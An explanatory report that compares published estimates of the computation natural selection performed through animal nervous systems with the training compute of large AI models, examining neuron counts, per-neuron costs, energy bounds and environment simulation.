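# Evolution's computation compared with the training compute of capable AI models

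## What is being compared, and why

Natural selection produced the human brain, and engineers now produce capable AI models by training them on very large computers. Researchers have estimated the computation behind each. The usual figure for evolution, from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is about 10^41 operations, a total for every animal nervous system since the first neurons. (TAI is "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.) The largest AI training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, a language model from xAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that it took about 5 x 10^26 operations.

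The figure for evolution's computation is two hundred trillion times the figure for Grok 4's training compute. Models trained with roughly as much compute as Grok 4 now match or beat skilled people at many tasks, so some of this ratio may reflect how much better the engineers' method is than nature's. But an unknown share has nothing to do with the quality of either method, because the two figures count different kinds of operation and the two processes produced different things.

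### The unit

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.7 and then adding 0.5 takes two FLOP. This report measures total computation in FLOP and rates of computation in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which older papers write as FLOPS.

Evolution's 10^41 FLOP is a little over fourteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than Grok 4's training compute. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives 10^16 FLOP/s as the speed of Japan's K computer, then the most powerful in the world. At that speed, Grok 4's training would take about 1,600 years. Evolution's computation would take about 3 x 10^17 years, more than twenty million times the age of the universe.

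Neurons do not add or multiply floating-point numbers, so every FLOP figure for animals rests on a judgement about how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate their neurons. The AI figure is firmer, but Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate largely on public statements from xAI, which are often vague, and attaches significant uncertainty to it. A tenfold error in that estimate would change the gap between the two figures by only one order of magnitude out of fourteen.

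Training compute, as Epoch AI uses the term, covers only the final run that produces a model. It omits earlier experiments, including designs that engineers tried and dropped, whereas evolution's total includes every lineage that died out.

### Selection and gradient descent as search

Natural selection can be described as a search through possible genomes for good ones. Mutation and sexual reproduction create variants, and the genes of variants that leave more offspring become more common. For example, if a mutation slightly sharpens a fish's eyesight, the fish catches a little more food and leaves a few more young, many of which carry the mutation. Over many generations, the sharper eye spreads. Massive Science, a popular science site, likens this to machine learning because both proceed by small steps in the right direction, with no foresight of where the steps lead.

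Evolution's computation comes from testing genomes, since each test requires growing an animal and letting it live, with its nervous system running the whole time. Shulman and Bostrom point out that scoring the candidates typically takes the most computation in any evolutionary algorithm (a program that imitates selection), so they count neurons rather than organisms. The 10^41 figure is best read as the total computation performed by all the brains that natural selection tested. Each lifetime yields very little information, because an animal's number of surviving offspring is a single score for the whole genome and doesn't show which genes helped and which did harm.

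Gradient descent searches a different space, the possible values of a neural network's parameters. A neural network is in effect a very long formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. A large language model has billions of them. Training starts from more or less random values. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and a formula turns the mismatch between the prediction and the actual text into a single number, the error. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the error would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with new text a great many times.

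Backpropagation is the algorithm that makes the gradient practical to compute. A network with only two parameters can show how it works. The network multiplies its input by the first parameter, 2, and then by the second, 3, so an input of 1 becomes 2, then 6. If the right answer is 5, the output is too high by 1, and the squared error is 1.

Now work backwards:

- At the output, the error rises at a rate of 2 for each unit of increase (the slope of a square is twice the distance from zero).
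- The second parameter multiplies an incoming value of 2, so its effect on the error is 2 x 2 = 4.
- The first parameter acts through the second, so its effect is 2 x 3 x 1 = 6.

The algorithm has to calculate the slope at the output only once, because both results use it. If the algorithm then subtracts a hundredth of each parameter's slope from that parameter, the parameters become 1.94 and 2.96, the output falls to about 5.74, and the squared error drops from 1 to about 0.55.

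A backward pass saves little computation in a network with two parameters, but a great deal in one with a billion. Nudging each of the billion parameters separately would take a billion extra runs of the network, while a backward pass computes all billion slopes with about as much computation as two runs. Natural selection has no equivalent of these slopes, which is the main reason to expect gradient descent to need less computation for the same result. The ratio of evolution's total computation to a model's training compute is not enough to determine how much less.

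### The raw gap and search efficiency

The raw gap is the estimated FLOP of evolution divided by the training FLOP of a given model, regardless of what each produced. When Epoch AI published its summary of Cotra's report in 2022, its example of a modern model was Google's PaLM, which used about 2.5 x 10^24 FLOP, nearly seventeen orders of magnitude less than evolution. Grok 4, released in 2025, used two hundred times as much computation as PaLM, so the raw gap shrank by a factor of two hundred. It shrank because developers paid for bigger training runs. Treating the raw gap as a measure of quality would wrongly imply that gradient descent had become two hundred times worse in three years.

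Search efficiency is the quantity of real interest. It means how little computation a method needs to reach a given capability, and it allows a comparison of two methods only at the same capability. An invented case shows how far the two measures can come apart. Suppose that methods A and B both produce programs that play some board game, and that these are the true costs of reaching two levels of play:

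| | Beginner level | Master level |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10^8 FLOP | 10^12 FLOP |
| Method B | 10^9 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP |

In the table, A needs a tenth as much computation as B to reach beginner level and a thousandth as much to reach master level. Suppose one team runs A to master level, using 10^12 FLOP, and another runs B only to beginner level, using 10^9. An observer who sees only these totals would wrongly conclude that B is a thousand times more efficient, because the totals don't show that the two runs reached different levels.

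The error can also run the other way. If the bottom right cell held 10^10 instead of 10^15, B would be a hundred times more efficient than A at master level, but the totals the observer saw would not change. A thousandfold gap in the totals is therefore compatible with either method being better.

Most of the figures needed to compare evolution with AI training are unknown. Nobody knows how much computation natural selection would need to produce something with Grok 4's abilities, which include writing software but not finding food, or how much gradient descent would need to produce everything a human brain does. The gap between evolution's computation and a model's training compute is informative to the extent that brains and models overlap in capability, or that someone runs both methods on the same task.

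### Where the comparison came from

The idea that evolution is evidence about AI is older than any of these numbers. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) argued that neither nature nor engineers can try every design, because the number of ways to combine parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. Both instead build in stages. (With ten possible parts for each of twelve positions there are 10^12 designs, but four subassemblies of three positions, each settled separately, leave only 4,000 to try.) He reasoned that because both face the same limits, a thing that evolved cannot be impossibly hard to design. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. He also took the octopus, whose large brain evolved separately from that of vertebrates, as a sign that intelligence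 is easier to build than people assume.

Moravec thought that computing power was the missing ingredient and that the machines of the day were about a million times too slow. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, expresses doubt that the ideas then current would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. The disagreement over whether the field lacked computation or insight continues in later writing on the subject.

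In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) compared the memory of large computers since the 1940s with the size of the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian period. He found that computers grew about as much in a decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years. Engineers were, in his phrase, "re-evolving mind" at ten million times the original speed. This early comparison resembles the raw gap and has the same weakness, because the size of a computer or nervous system doesn't by itself measure what it could do.

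The philosopher David Chalmers gave the simplest version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). Its two premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do so, people probably can too, before long. Evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be much faster. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He thought the bottleneck was software, and that nobody was yet close to the right algorithms. He also listed possible objections, including that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck.

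Shulman and Bostrom considered the possibility that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. Observers can exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence evolves easily. This is an observation selection effect, and most of their paper deals with it. They also asked how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer, which leads directly to the modern comparison. They estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. Multiplying that rate by the roughly thirty million seconds in a year gives a total of roughly 3 x 10^38 to 3 x 10^51 FLOP, which can be compared with Cotra's total. They concluded that even a century of continued growth in computing power would not be enough to run the simulation.

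Shulman and Bostrom did not think that engineers would need as much computation as evolution used. Much of natural selection's work went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep turning up generation after generation. A designed search could avoid such waste. Their whole argument depended on the size of the saving, but they found no basis for estimating it and wrote that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Today's comparison is appealing partly because trained models appear to provide the missing figure, about 14 orders of magnitude.

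In her report, which came between the two, Cotra used evolution's total as one of several guesses at the compute needed to train transformative AI. She gave this "evolution anchor" a weight of only 10%. For another guess, with a median near 10^33 FLOP, she assumed a search that Epoch AI describes as a lot more efficient than evolution because it uses gradients. So in 2020, before anyone had trained a model on the scale of Grok 4, her framework already allowed for several orders of magnitude of improvement from better search.

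The size of the true saving also bears on the complexity brake, a well-known argument for pessimism about AI. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 article, summarised in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), that progress on intelligence slows because each further step requires understanding a more complex system. They concluded that neither brain science nor AI research was likely to deliver human-level software by 2045.

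The brake limits understanding, so it does not apply to a method that works without it. Within days, Cannon (2011) made a version of this reply about brain scanning in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had an answer to the scanning argument, since a scan is of little use to someone who does not know how the scanned parts behave. An argument based on search is harder for them to answer, because natural selection produced brains without a theory of brains. Moravec had already written that his own step-by-step path "demands no great theories or insights".

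The reply has practical force only if the search takes a feasible amount of compute. A search that takes 10^41 FLOP would show that understanding is unnecessary in principle, but it wouldn't help anyone build such a system. A large company could afford a search that reaches similar abilities with 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. This still takes some understanding, because people had to invent backpropagation, design the networks and choose the data. But people can learn more about how to set up a learning process while still understanding little about how the brain, or the trained network itself, works.

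## Counting animals and neurons

The two main estimates of evolution's computation multiply three quantities: the number of neurons (or animals) alive at a typical moment, the FLOP/s a computer would need to imitate each one, and the number of seconds since neurons first appeared. Biologists can roughly count animals, and the two estimates differ by less than a factor of two on the age of nervous systems. But published values for the FLOP/s needed to imitate a neuron differ by a factor of ten billion, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the total.

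### Why neurons and not genomes or cells

Natural selection acts on all living things, and most of them have no neurons. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single cells) alive today at 4 to 6 x 10^30, compared with 10^19 insects. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes an attempt to count what goes on in all those cells instead. About 10^31 cells, with 10^6 letters of DNA each, copy themselves roughly every 10^6 seconds. Over three billion years, that makes 10^48 copy operations, or closer to 10^50 if reading genes and building proteins are included.

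Yampolskiy also quotes a rate of about 10^39 operations per second, which assumes that cells read all the DNA on Earth all the time, at 30 letters per second. Over three billion years, this comes to about 10^56 operations, a million times the other total. Nobody knows what share of their DNA cells really read at once.

Shulman and Bostrom left these operations out for two reasons. First, engineers can skip much of evolution's early work, since computers run on electricity and nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. Second, copying a genome only produces a candidate, and they expected most of the computation to go into testing it. They cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, which gives the number of tests but not how much computation each one took.

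Starting the count at the first neuron is still open to dispute, because it assumes that everything earlier required no computation. Eric Baum, who made the estimate, argued that some earlier developments also matter for AI, including how the genome is organised.

### Shulman and Bostrom's calculation

The calculation starts with 10^19 insects. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000, a fruit fly 100,000, and many smaller insects perhaps a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom gave every insect a fruit fly's brain, knowing that this was generous, and got 10^24 neurons. They then multiplied by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals, copepods (tiny crustaceans that drift in the sea) and other animals, for a total of 10^25. Humans had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons before farming, when there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each.

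The cost of simulating one neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom list four levels:

- Models that treat whole groups of neurons as units need about 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.
- Very simple models of single neurons need about 1,000.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the flow of ions through the cell membrane that produces each electrical pulse, needs 1.2 million.
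- Models that divide a neuron into many compartments and calculate the voltage in each need 10^9 to 10^10.

Finally, they compressed a billion years of evolution into a one-year run, which multiplies the required speed by 10^9 and gives their range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. At that rate, the full run would take 3 x 10^38 to 3 x 10^51 FLOP.

The low end of this range looks wrong. With the least demanding neuron models, the inputs give 10^25 neurons x 1 FLOP/s x 10^9, or 10^34 FLOP/s. To get 10^31, each neuron would have to use 0.001 FLOP/s, a thousand times less than anything on the list. This is probably a slip; subtracting the three orders of magnitude for the least demanding models twice would give 10^31. Yampolskiy reprinted the whole passage six years later with the figure unchanged.

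With the low end corrected, the total ranges from 3 x 10^41 to 3 x 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is well inside the printed range but just below the corrected one.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built her estimate on nematodes, small roundworms that live in soil and on the sea floor in enormous numbers. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 2 x 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. (A few lines later she refers to about a billion years, which would be 3 x 10^16. The difference hardly matters here.)

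For the number of nematodes alive at any time she took 10^21, the middle of the range of 10^20 to 10^22 in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, a web page that compiles animal populations. She assumed that each worm's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The only support she gave for this number is a footnote saying that *C. elegans*, a nematode that biologists have studied closely, has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. So she allowed a little over one FLOP per second for each synapse. The rest is multiplication:

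10^21 worms x 10^4 FLOP/s x 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

At Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, seven billion people perform about 7 x 10^24 FLOP/s, close to the 10^25 FLOP/s of all nematodes. She inferred that the smallest and largest brains contribute about equally today. But people were far rarer for most of history and tiny animals probably weren't, so she concluded that the average ancestor was tiny.

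Human brains could not have dominated the total, since the 10^7 people in Shulman and Bostrom's pre-farming world would have performed 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' share. This comparison doesn't test the nematode figures themselves, because the human estimate doesn't use them. It also leaves out animals between nematodes and humans, such as insects and fish.

Cotra called the evolution anchor "the one I have spent the least time thinking about", and wrote that she hadn't investigated the inputs very thoroughly and expected that more research could easily improve them. She knew that her total left out the precursors of neurons, and that for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. But she also thought engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations, which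 would be a reason to put the computation needed to train transformative AI below 10^41. She kept her central guess at 10^41, partly to make up for the omissions, and called this an "easy fudge".

### How many animals and neurons there are

Much of the work on neuron totals comes from people interested in animal welfare. For example, What We Owe the Future's *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023) uses neurons as a rough guide to how much concern an animal deserves. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018) is closer to this report's subject because it was commissioned by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later advised Cotra on her report.

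Cotra's estimate of the number of nematodes was about right. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, estimate that surface soils hold 4.4 x 10^20 nematodes. Eukaryote Writes Blog adds about 9 x 10^19 tiny animals on the ocean floor, most of them nematodes. The two figures add up to about half of Cotra's, without counting nematodes deeper in the soil. *Biodiversity restated* (2025) lists an average of a million nematodes per square metre of soil, which gives a cruder, lower estimate of a little more than 10^20 across all the world's land.

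None of these numbers is precise, because nematodes are unevenly spread. In the 6,825 samples of *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition*, the median is 859 worms per 100 grams of dry soil, but the mean is 2,671 because a few samples hold more than 20,000. The median for tundra is about sixty times that for hot deserts. A global total therefore depends a lot on how well researchers have mapped the richest soils.

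Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the number of insects holds up, but their assumption about insect brains does not. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. It found about 10^19 arthropods (animals with jointed legs and an outer skeleton, including insects, spiders and mites) in the world's soils, give or take a factor of two. But more than 95% of these are mites and springtails, which are tiny wingless relatives of insects, and only about one in two hundred is an ant. Mites and springtails also made up most of the "insects" in counts from English fields reported in 1952, according to Eukaryote Writes Blog.

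No one appears to have counted a springtail's neurons. Eukaryote Writes Blog uses an estimate of 5,800, made by scaling down a fruit fly's count by body size. If mites and springtails each have that many neurons, and the remaining 5% of land arthropods each have as many as a fruit fly's brain, land arthropods have about 10^23 neurons in total. That is a tenth of Shulman and Bostrom's figure for insects.

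| Animals | Number alive | Neurons each | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 5 x 10^20 | 302 | 1.5 x 10^23 |
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 5,800 | 6 x 10^22 |
| Other soil arthropods | 5 x 10^17 | 100,000 | 5 x 10^22 |
| Marine arthropods | 10^20 | 700 | 7 x 10^22 |
| Fish | up to 3 x 10^16 | 5 million | 4 x 10^22 to 1.4 x 10^23 |
| Humans | 7 x 10^9 | 9 x 10^10 | 6 x 10^20 |

The nematode row has the most reliable neuron count. *C. elegans* has exactly 302 neurons, and BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of small free-living metazoans* gives just under 300 for the smallest worms. The marine row is poorly supported. Its headcount is a rounded estimate that Reducing Suffering reproduces from a 2018 survey of the world's biomass, while Eukaryote Writes Blog gives only 8 x 10^18 copepods and similar animals. The figure of 700 neurons is extrapolated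 from one count of 400 in a larval copepod. The high figure for fish assumes that nearly all fish are the size of a bristlemouth, a deep-sea fish about four centimetres long, and have the brain of a zebrafish.

The rows add up to about 4 x 10^23 neurons, one twenty-fifth of Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25. Eukaryote Writes Blog gives 3 x 10^23 to 10^24 in its summary and up to 3 x 10^24 in its full text. The summary's range is more reliable because the higher total relies on a nematode figure that doesn't follow from the blog's own worm counts.

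Eukaryote Writes Blog also estimated the total neuron-years (one neuron living for one year) in the history of animal life. Its low estimate, 10^32, is a low count of today's neurons multiplied by the 470 million years since insects appeared. Its high estimate, 7 x 10^32, assumes the number of neurons rose and fell with the mass of multicellular life over 540 million years. Shulman and Bostrom's inputs imply 10^34 neuron-years. Cotra's imply 10^32, although she counted only worms.

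### What a neuron costs

Cotra's estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm works out to 33 FLOP/s per neuron, while her estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain works out to more than 10,000 per neuron. Human neurons have far more connections, which helps explain the difference. A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, while *C. elegans* has about 25 per neuron. Per synapse, both estimates come to between 1 and 10 FLOP/s.

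A simple argument supports a number of this size. Cotra cites an estimate that each human synapse passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times per second. In the simplest neural networks, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP, every time the network runs. If a signal at a synapse also counts as two FLOP, a synapse needs 0.2 to 4 FLOP/s and a worm needs 1,500 to 30,000 FLOP/s, a range that includes Cotra's 10^4. However, the signalling rates are for humans, and Cotra gave no evidence that worms have similar rates.

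Treating a synapse like a parameter suits a comparison with AI training because it counts the same kind of operation in both, but it may leave out much of what a neuron does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the human brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least a hundred thousand times Cotra's estimate. If the same increase applies to worms, evolution's total rises to between 10^46 and 10^47 FLOP.

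Counting by synapse also makes nematodes a poor stand-in for other animals, because they have so few synapses per neuron. If a fish neuron has 1,000 synapses, the bottom of the human range, then 10^23 fish neurons would perform about 10^26 FLOP/s, ten times as much as all the nematodes in Cotra's estimate. Fish evolved later than nematodes, and the 1,000 is a guess, but her total could easily be ten times too low for this reason alone.

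### Counting whole populations

Yampolskiy quotes another way to measure evolution, by counting generations. There have been about 10^12 since life began, and a phone performs more steps than that in an hour. The enormous totals come from counting all the animals alive at the same time. A line of worms living one at a time would have performed only 10^20 FLOP since the first neurons, far less than it takes to train a modern language model. Even if the animals in that line had human brains for the last million years, the total would be only 3 x 10^28 FLOP.

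Selection works by comparing animals, so the search's computation includes the animals that fail. But Cotra's 10^21 is the number of nematodes of every species, and *Biodiversity restated* lists 25,000 known species. Our ancestors at any given time belonged to one species. An average nematode species has at most 4 x 10^16 members, and counting only one species of that size at a time would cut the total from 10^41 to at most 4 x 10^36.

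One argument for counting every species is that nobody could have known in advance which one would lead to humans, so a program repeating evolution from the start would have to run them all. Other species were also the predators, prey and competitors that made intelligence useful. But an engineer might supply the same challenges with much less computation. Shulman and Bostrom thought it plausible that a good test of an artificial creature would need far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime.

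Past population sizes are a smaller worry. Cotra assumed that tiny animals have always been about as common as they are now, and the two histories considered on Eukaryote Writes Blog differ by only a factor of seven.

### Which input matters most

The table below starts from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cotra's value | Alternative | New total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
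| Time since first neurons | 10^16 seconds | 3 x 10^16 | 3 x 10^41 |
| Nematodes alive | 10^21 | 10^20 to 10^22 | 10^40 to 10^42 |
| Fish | left out | 10^23 neurons with 1,000 synapses each | 10^42 |
| Species counted | all nematodes | one species at a time | at most 4 x 10^36 |
| FLOP/s per worm, cheapest model | 10^4 | 300 | 3 x 10^39 |
| FLOP/s per worm, Hodgkin-Huxley model | 10^4 | 4 x 10^8 | 4 x 10^45 |
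| FLOP/s per worm, most detailed model | 10^4 | 4 x 10^12 | 4 x 10^49 |

The computation assumed per neuron can change the total by ten orders of magnitude. Counting one species at a time lowers the total by more than four, while the age of nervous systems and the number of worms change it by two at most. The whole width of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range also comes from the computation assumed per neuron, because they held everything else fixed. Better surveys of soil animals would therefore do little to narrow either estimate.

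The raw gap between evolution's computation and AI training compute depends on the neuron model used to estimate evolution's total. That total exceeds Grok 4's 5 x 10^26 FLOP by just under thirteen orders of magnitude with the neuron model that needs the least compute, and by almost twenty-three with the most detailed one. The usual figure of fourteen assumes that a synapse is equivalent to about one FLOP per second.

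The simpler neuron models probably deserve more weight in a comparison with AI. The detailed ones estimate the computation needed to reproduce a neuron's biology, including the voltage in every branch, and no developer would train an AI model that way. Language models consist of very simple units and still write working software, which suggests that much of that detail is unnecessary for intelligence. But it doesn't prove that a worm or a fish could function with units this simple and no more synapses than it has now. If it takes a thousand artificial neurons to match one real neuron, a fair count would include them all, and evolution's total would rise a thousandfold.

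## Ways the evolution estimate could be too high or too low

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP could be too high or too low for the computation animal nervous systems performed, or it could be right about that and still be a poor guide to how much a second run of evolution would need. Ahuja and Schmidt noted in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that critics of the figure don't make this distinction explicit. The distinction matters because the planet's energy supply limits how much computation nervous systems can have performed, while the computation needed to simulate a world and the luck of evolving intelligence at all affect only how much a second run would need.

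### Energy

Brains get their energy from food, and almost all of that energy comes originally from sunlight. The sunlight Earth has absorbed therefore limits how much computation animals can have done, no matter how many worms there were.

Estimating computation from energy requires a figure for the energy used per operation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum for erasing a bit, which means setting it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Afterwards the bit holds no trace of its earlier value, and the laws of thermodynamics require this loss to release some heat. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) gives the minimum, known as the Landauer limit, as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 x 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is 3 x 10^-21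 joules. A colder computer could erase bits with less energy, and one that never erased anything could in principle avoid the limit.

The researcher Ege Erdil applied the limit to the whole planet. Earth absorbs about 4 x 10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates about as much back into space. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, that energy would pay for 10^47 erasures a year. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's account, Erdil then reduced the number for four reasons:

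- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3, so each erasure costs a hundred times as much (two orders of magnitude).
- One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures (two to three orders).
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the minimum (four to five orders).
- Most of the energy plays no part in evolution (two to three orders).

The reductions come to between ten and thirteen orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. He meant this as a ceiling, and in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* he described it as big enough to be safe. The temperature correction comes from physics, but the other three are judgements. The ceiling would be 10^46 with all of them at their mildest and 10^43 with all of them at their harshest, both above Cotra's figure.

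The limit also suggests that the highest totals in the previous section, which reached 4 x 10^49 FLOP with the most detailed neuron model, are too high. A human brain uses about 20 watts. At body temperature, that is enough power for at most 7 x 10^21 erasures per second, or between 7 x 10^18 and 7 x 10^19 FLOP/s at Erdil's rate of 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP. Coefficient Giving's report on brain computation uses the same principle to cap its estimates. The most detailed model would need about 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. If Erdil's rate is roughly right, no brain has the energy to perform that many FLOP, even with perfect efficiency. The totals based on this model are better read as the computation a computer would need to simulate the neurons than as computation that evolution performed.

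Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human. At Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain performs 5 x 10^13 FLOP per joule, but the whole body uses about 100 watts, which lowers the figure to 10^13. They reasoned that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the average joule of sunlight does, since much sunlight never reaches the ground. Applying the human rate to all of Earth's sunlight should therefore give an upper bound on evolution's computation.

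Ahuja and Schmidt's sunlight-based upper bounds on evolution's computation are 6 x 10^40 FLOP with the brain's efficiency and 2 x 10^40 with the body's. Nervous systems use only a small part of the energy in sunlight, so these bounds should be far above Cotra's neuron-based estimate of 10^41. Both are below it, so one of the two calculations must be wrong. Ahuja and Schmidt thought Cotra's estimate was too high and suggested replacing it with 2 x 10^40.

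The arithmetic implies the opposite. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet behind their review, divides the available energy by the energy cost of one FLOP. A billion years of sunlight is 4 x 10^33 joules. The last column below repeats this calculation using that energy and the efficiencies above.

| Efficiency | Their upper bound (FLOP) | Their best guess (FLOP) | Recalculated (FLOP) |
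|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 6 x 10^40 | 9 x 10^37 | 2 x 10^47 |
| Whole body | 2 x 10^40 | 2 x 10^37 | 4 x 10^46 |

Working backwards from either of Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses gives an energy supply of about 1.8 x 10^24 joules, as does working backwards from their upper bound for the Landauer method, 6 x 10^46, at 3 kelvin. That is less than half their figure for the energy Earth absorbs in one year, so the calculation seems to have left out the factor of a billion years. They published the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked.

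The energy methods agree once the billion years are restored. The recalculated brain figure assumes that all sunlight goes into computing. Reducing it by Erdil's two to three orders of magnitude for energy that evolution didn't use gives 2 x 10^44 to 2 x 10^45 FLOP, close to his ceiling.

Energy therefore gives no reason to think that 10^41 is too high. At the brain's efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 2 x 10^27 joules, about 500 years of sunlight out of a billion years. But a limit this loose can't confirm the figure either. The limit also shares the largest uncertainty in the neuron count, because published estimates of the brain's computation run from 10^12 to 7 x 10^21 FLOP/s, and a higher value raises both the limit and the count. The human brain's efficiency also may not apply to other animals, such as worms. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) reports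 that the energy efficiency of a cell's computations depends strongly on the cell's size and architecture.

### The environment

Cotra's total counts only the computation done by nervous systems. A worm's neurons respond to soil, food, other worms and predators, and anyone who reran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate these, so the total could be too low.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, made this objection in a blog post, *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Sempere compared the problem to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Running AlphaGo means simulating the board as well as the player. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but nobody knows how rich a world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

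According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, listed three things that a rerun of evolution would need: a complex environment, a space of possible brain designs as broad as the one evolution explored (including brains whose wiring changes during life), and a way to connect brains to the environment. The third requires simulating at least the relevant parts of bodies, such as eyes and limbs. Lin thought that the simulation might take a significant fraction of the total computation but did not estimate how much.

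Sempere offered two computing rates as reference points. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 x 10^11 FLOP/s, which he got by adding the speeds of the recommended processor and graphics card. A new supercomputer for weather and climate runs at 6 x 10^16 FLOP/s. The nervous systems in Cotra's estimate together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so adding even the supercomputer's rate would increase that figure by less than one part in a hundred million.

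Ahuja and Schmidt turned rates into totals by assuming the hardware ran for a billion years. They got 5 x 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 x 10^29 FLOP for the atmosphere, using an older machine at 4 x 10^13 FLOP/s for the latter. They acknowledged that the real requirement would be lower, partly because the hardware can simulate a day in much less than a day (25 minutes on the older machine). Adding either total to the estimate of 10^41 FLOP would barely change it.

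These examples may understate the compute needed to simulate the environment. One copy of Minecraft serves a few players, but Cotra assumes 10^21 worms alive at once. Giving each worm its own copy would take 5 x 10^32 FLOP/s, or 5 x 10^48 FLOP over her 10^16 seconds, nearly eight orders of magnitude more than simulating the neurons. The weather model covers the whole planet but simulates only the air, and Sempere did not know how finely it divides the atmosphere.

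Simulating the environment takes far less computation if organisms share one world than if each has its own. If the shared environment were given 10^25 FLOP/s, the same as the neurons, the total would only double. Spread over Earth's surface of 5 x 10^14 square metres, this comes to 2 x 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. A patch five metres by five, containing some fifty million worms, would then have as much computing power as Minecraft needs. Whether that is enough depends on how much of a worm's surroundings matters to its fitness, and neither Sempere nor Ahuja and Schmidt found a way to settle this. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to define the simplest adequate world and gave up.

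*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Meandering Moose, argues that neurons have no special place in evolution's computation. Within one lifetime, a brain's activity changes the brain and makes it more capable. Across generations, the changes are in DNA, and an animal's thoughts affect whether its DNA is passed on only by helping it survive and breed, as its heartbeat also does. On this view, a true upper bound has to include bodies and surroundings down to the level of molecules. Simulating every molecule would take far more computation than simulating neurons alone.

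The post assumes one operation per second for each atom, 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, these inputs give 10^60 operations, nineteen orders of magnitude more than Cotra's total. The post lists the result as 10^70, which doesn't follow from its inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that the factor of 10^6 was arbitrary and that one operation per atom per second was almost certainly too low, because atoms affect one another.

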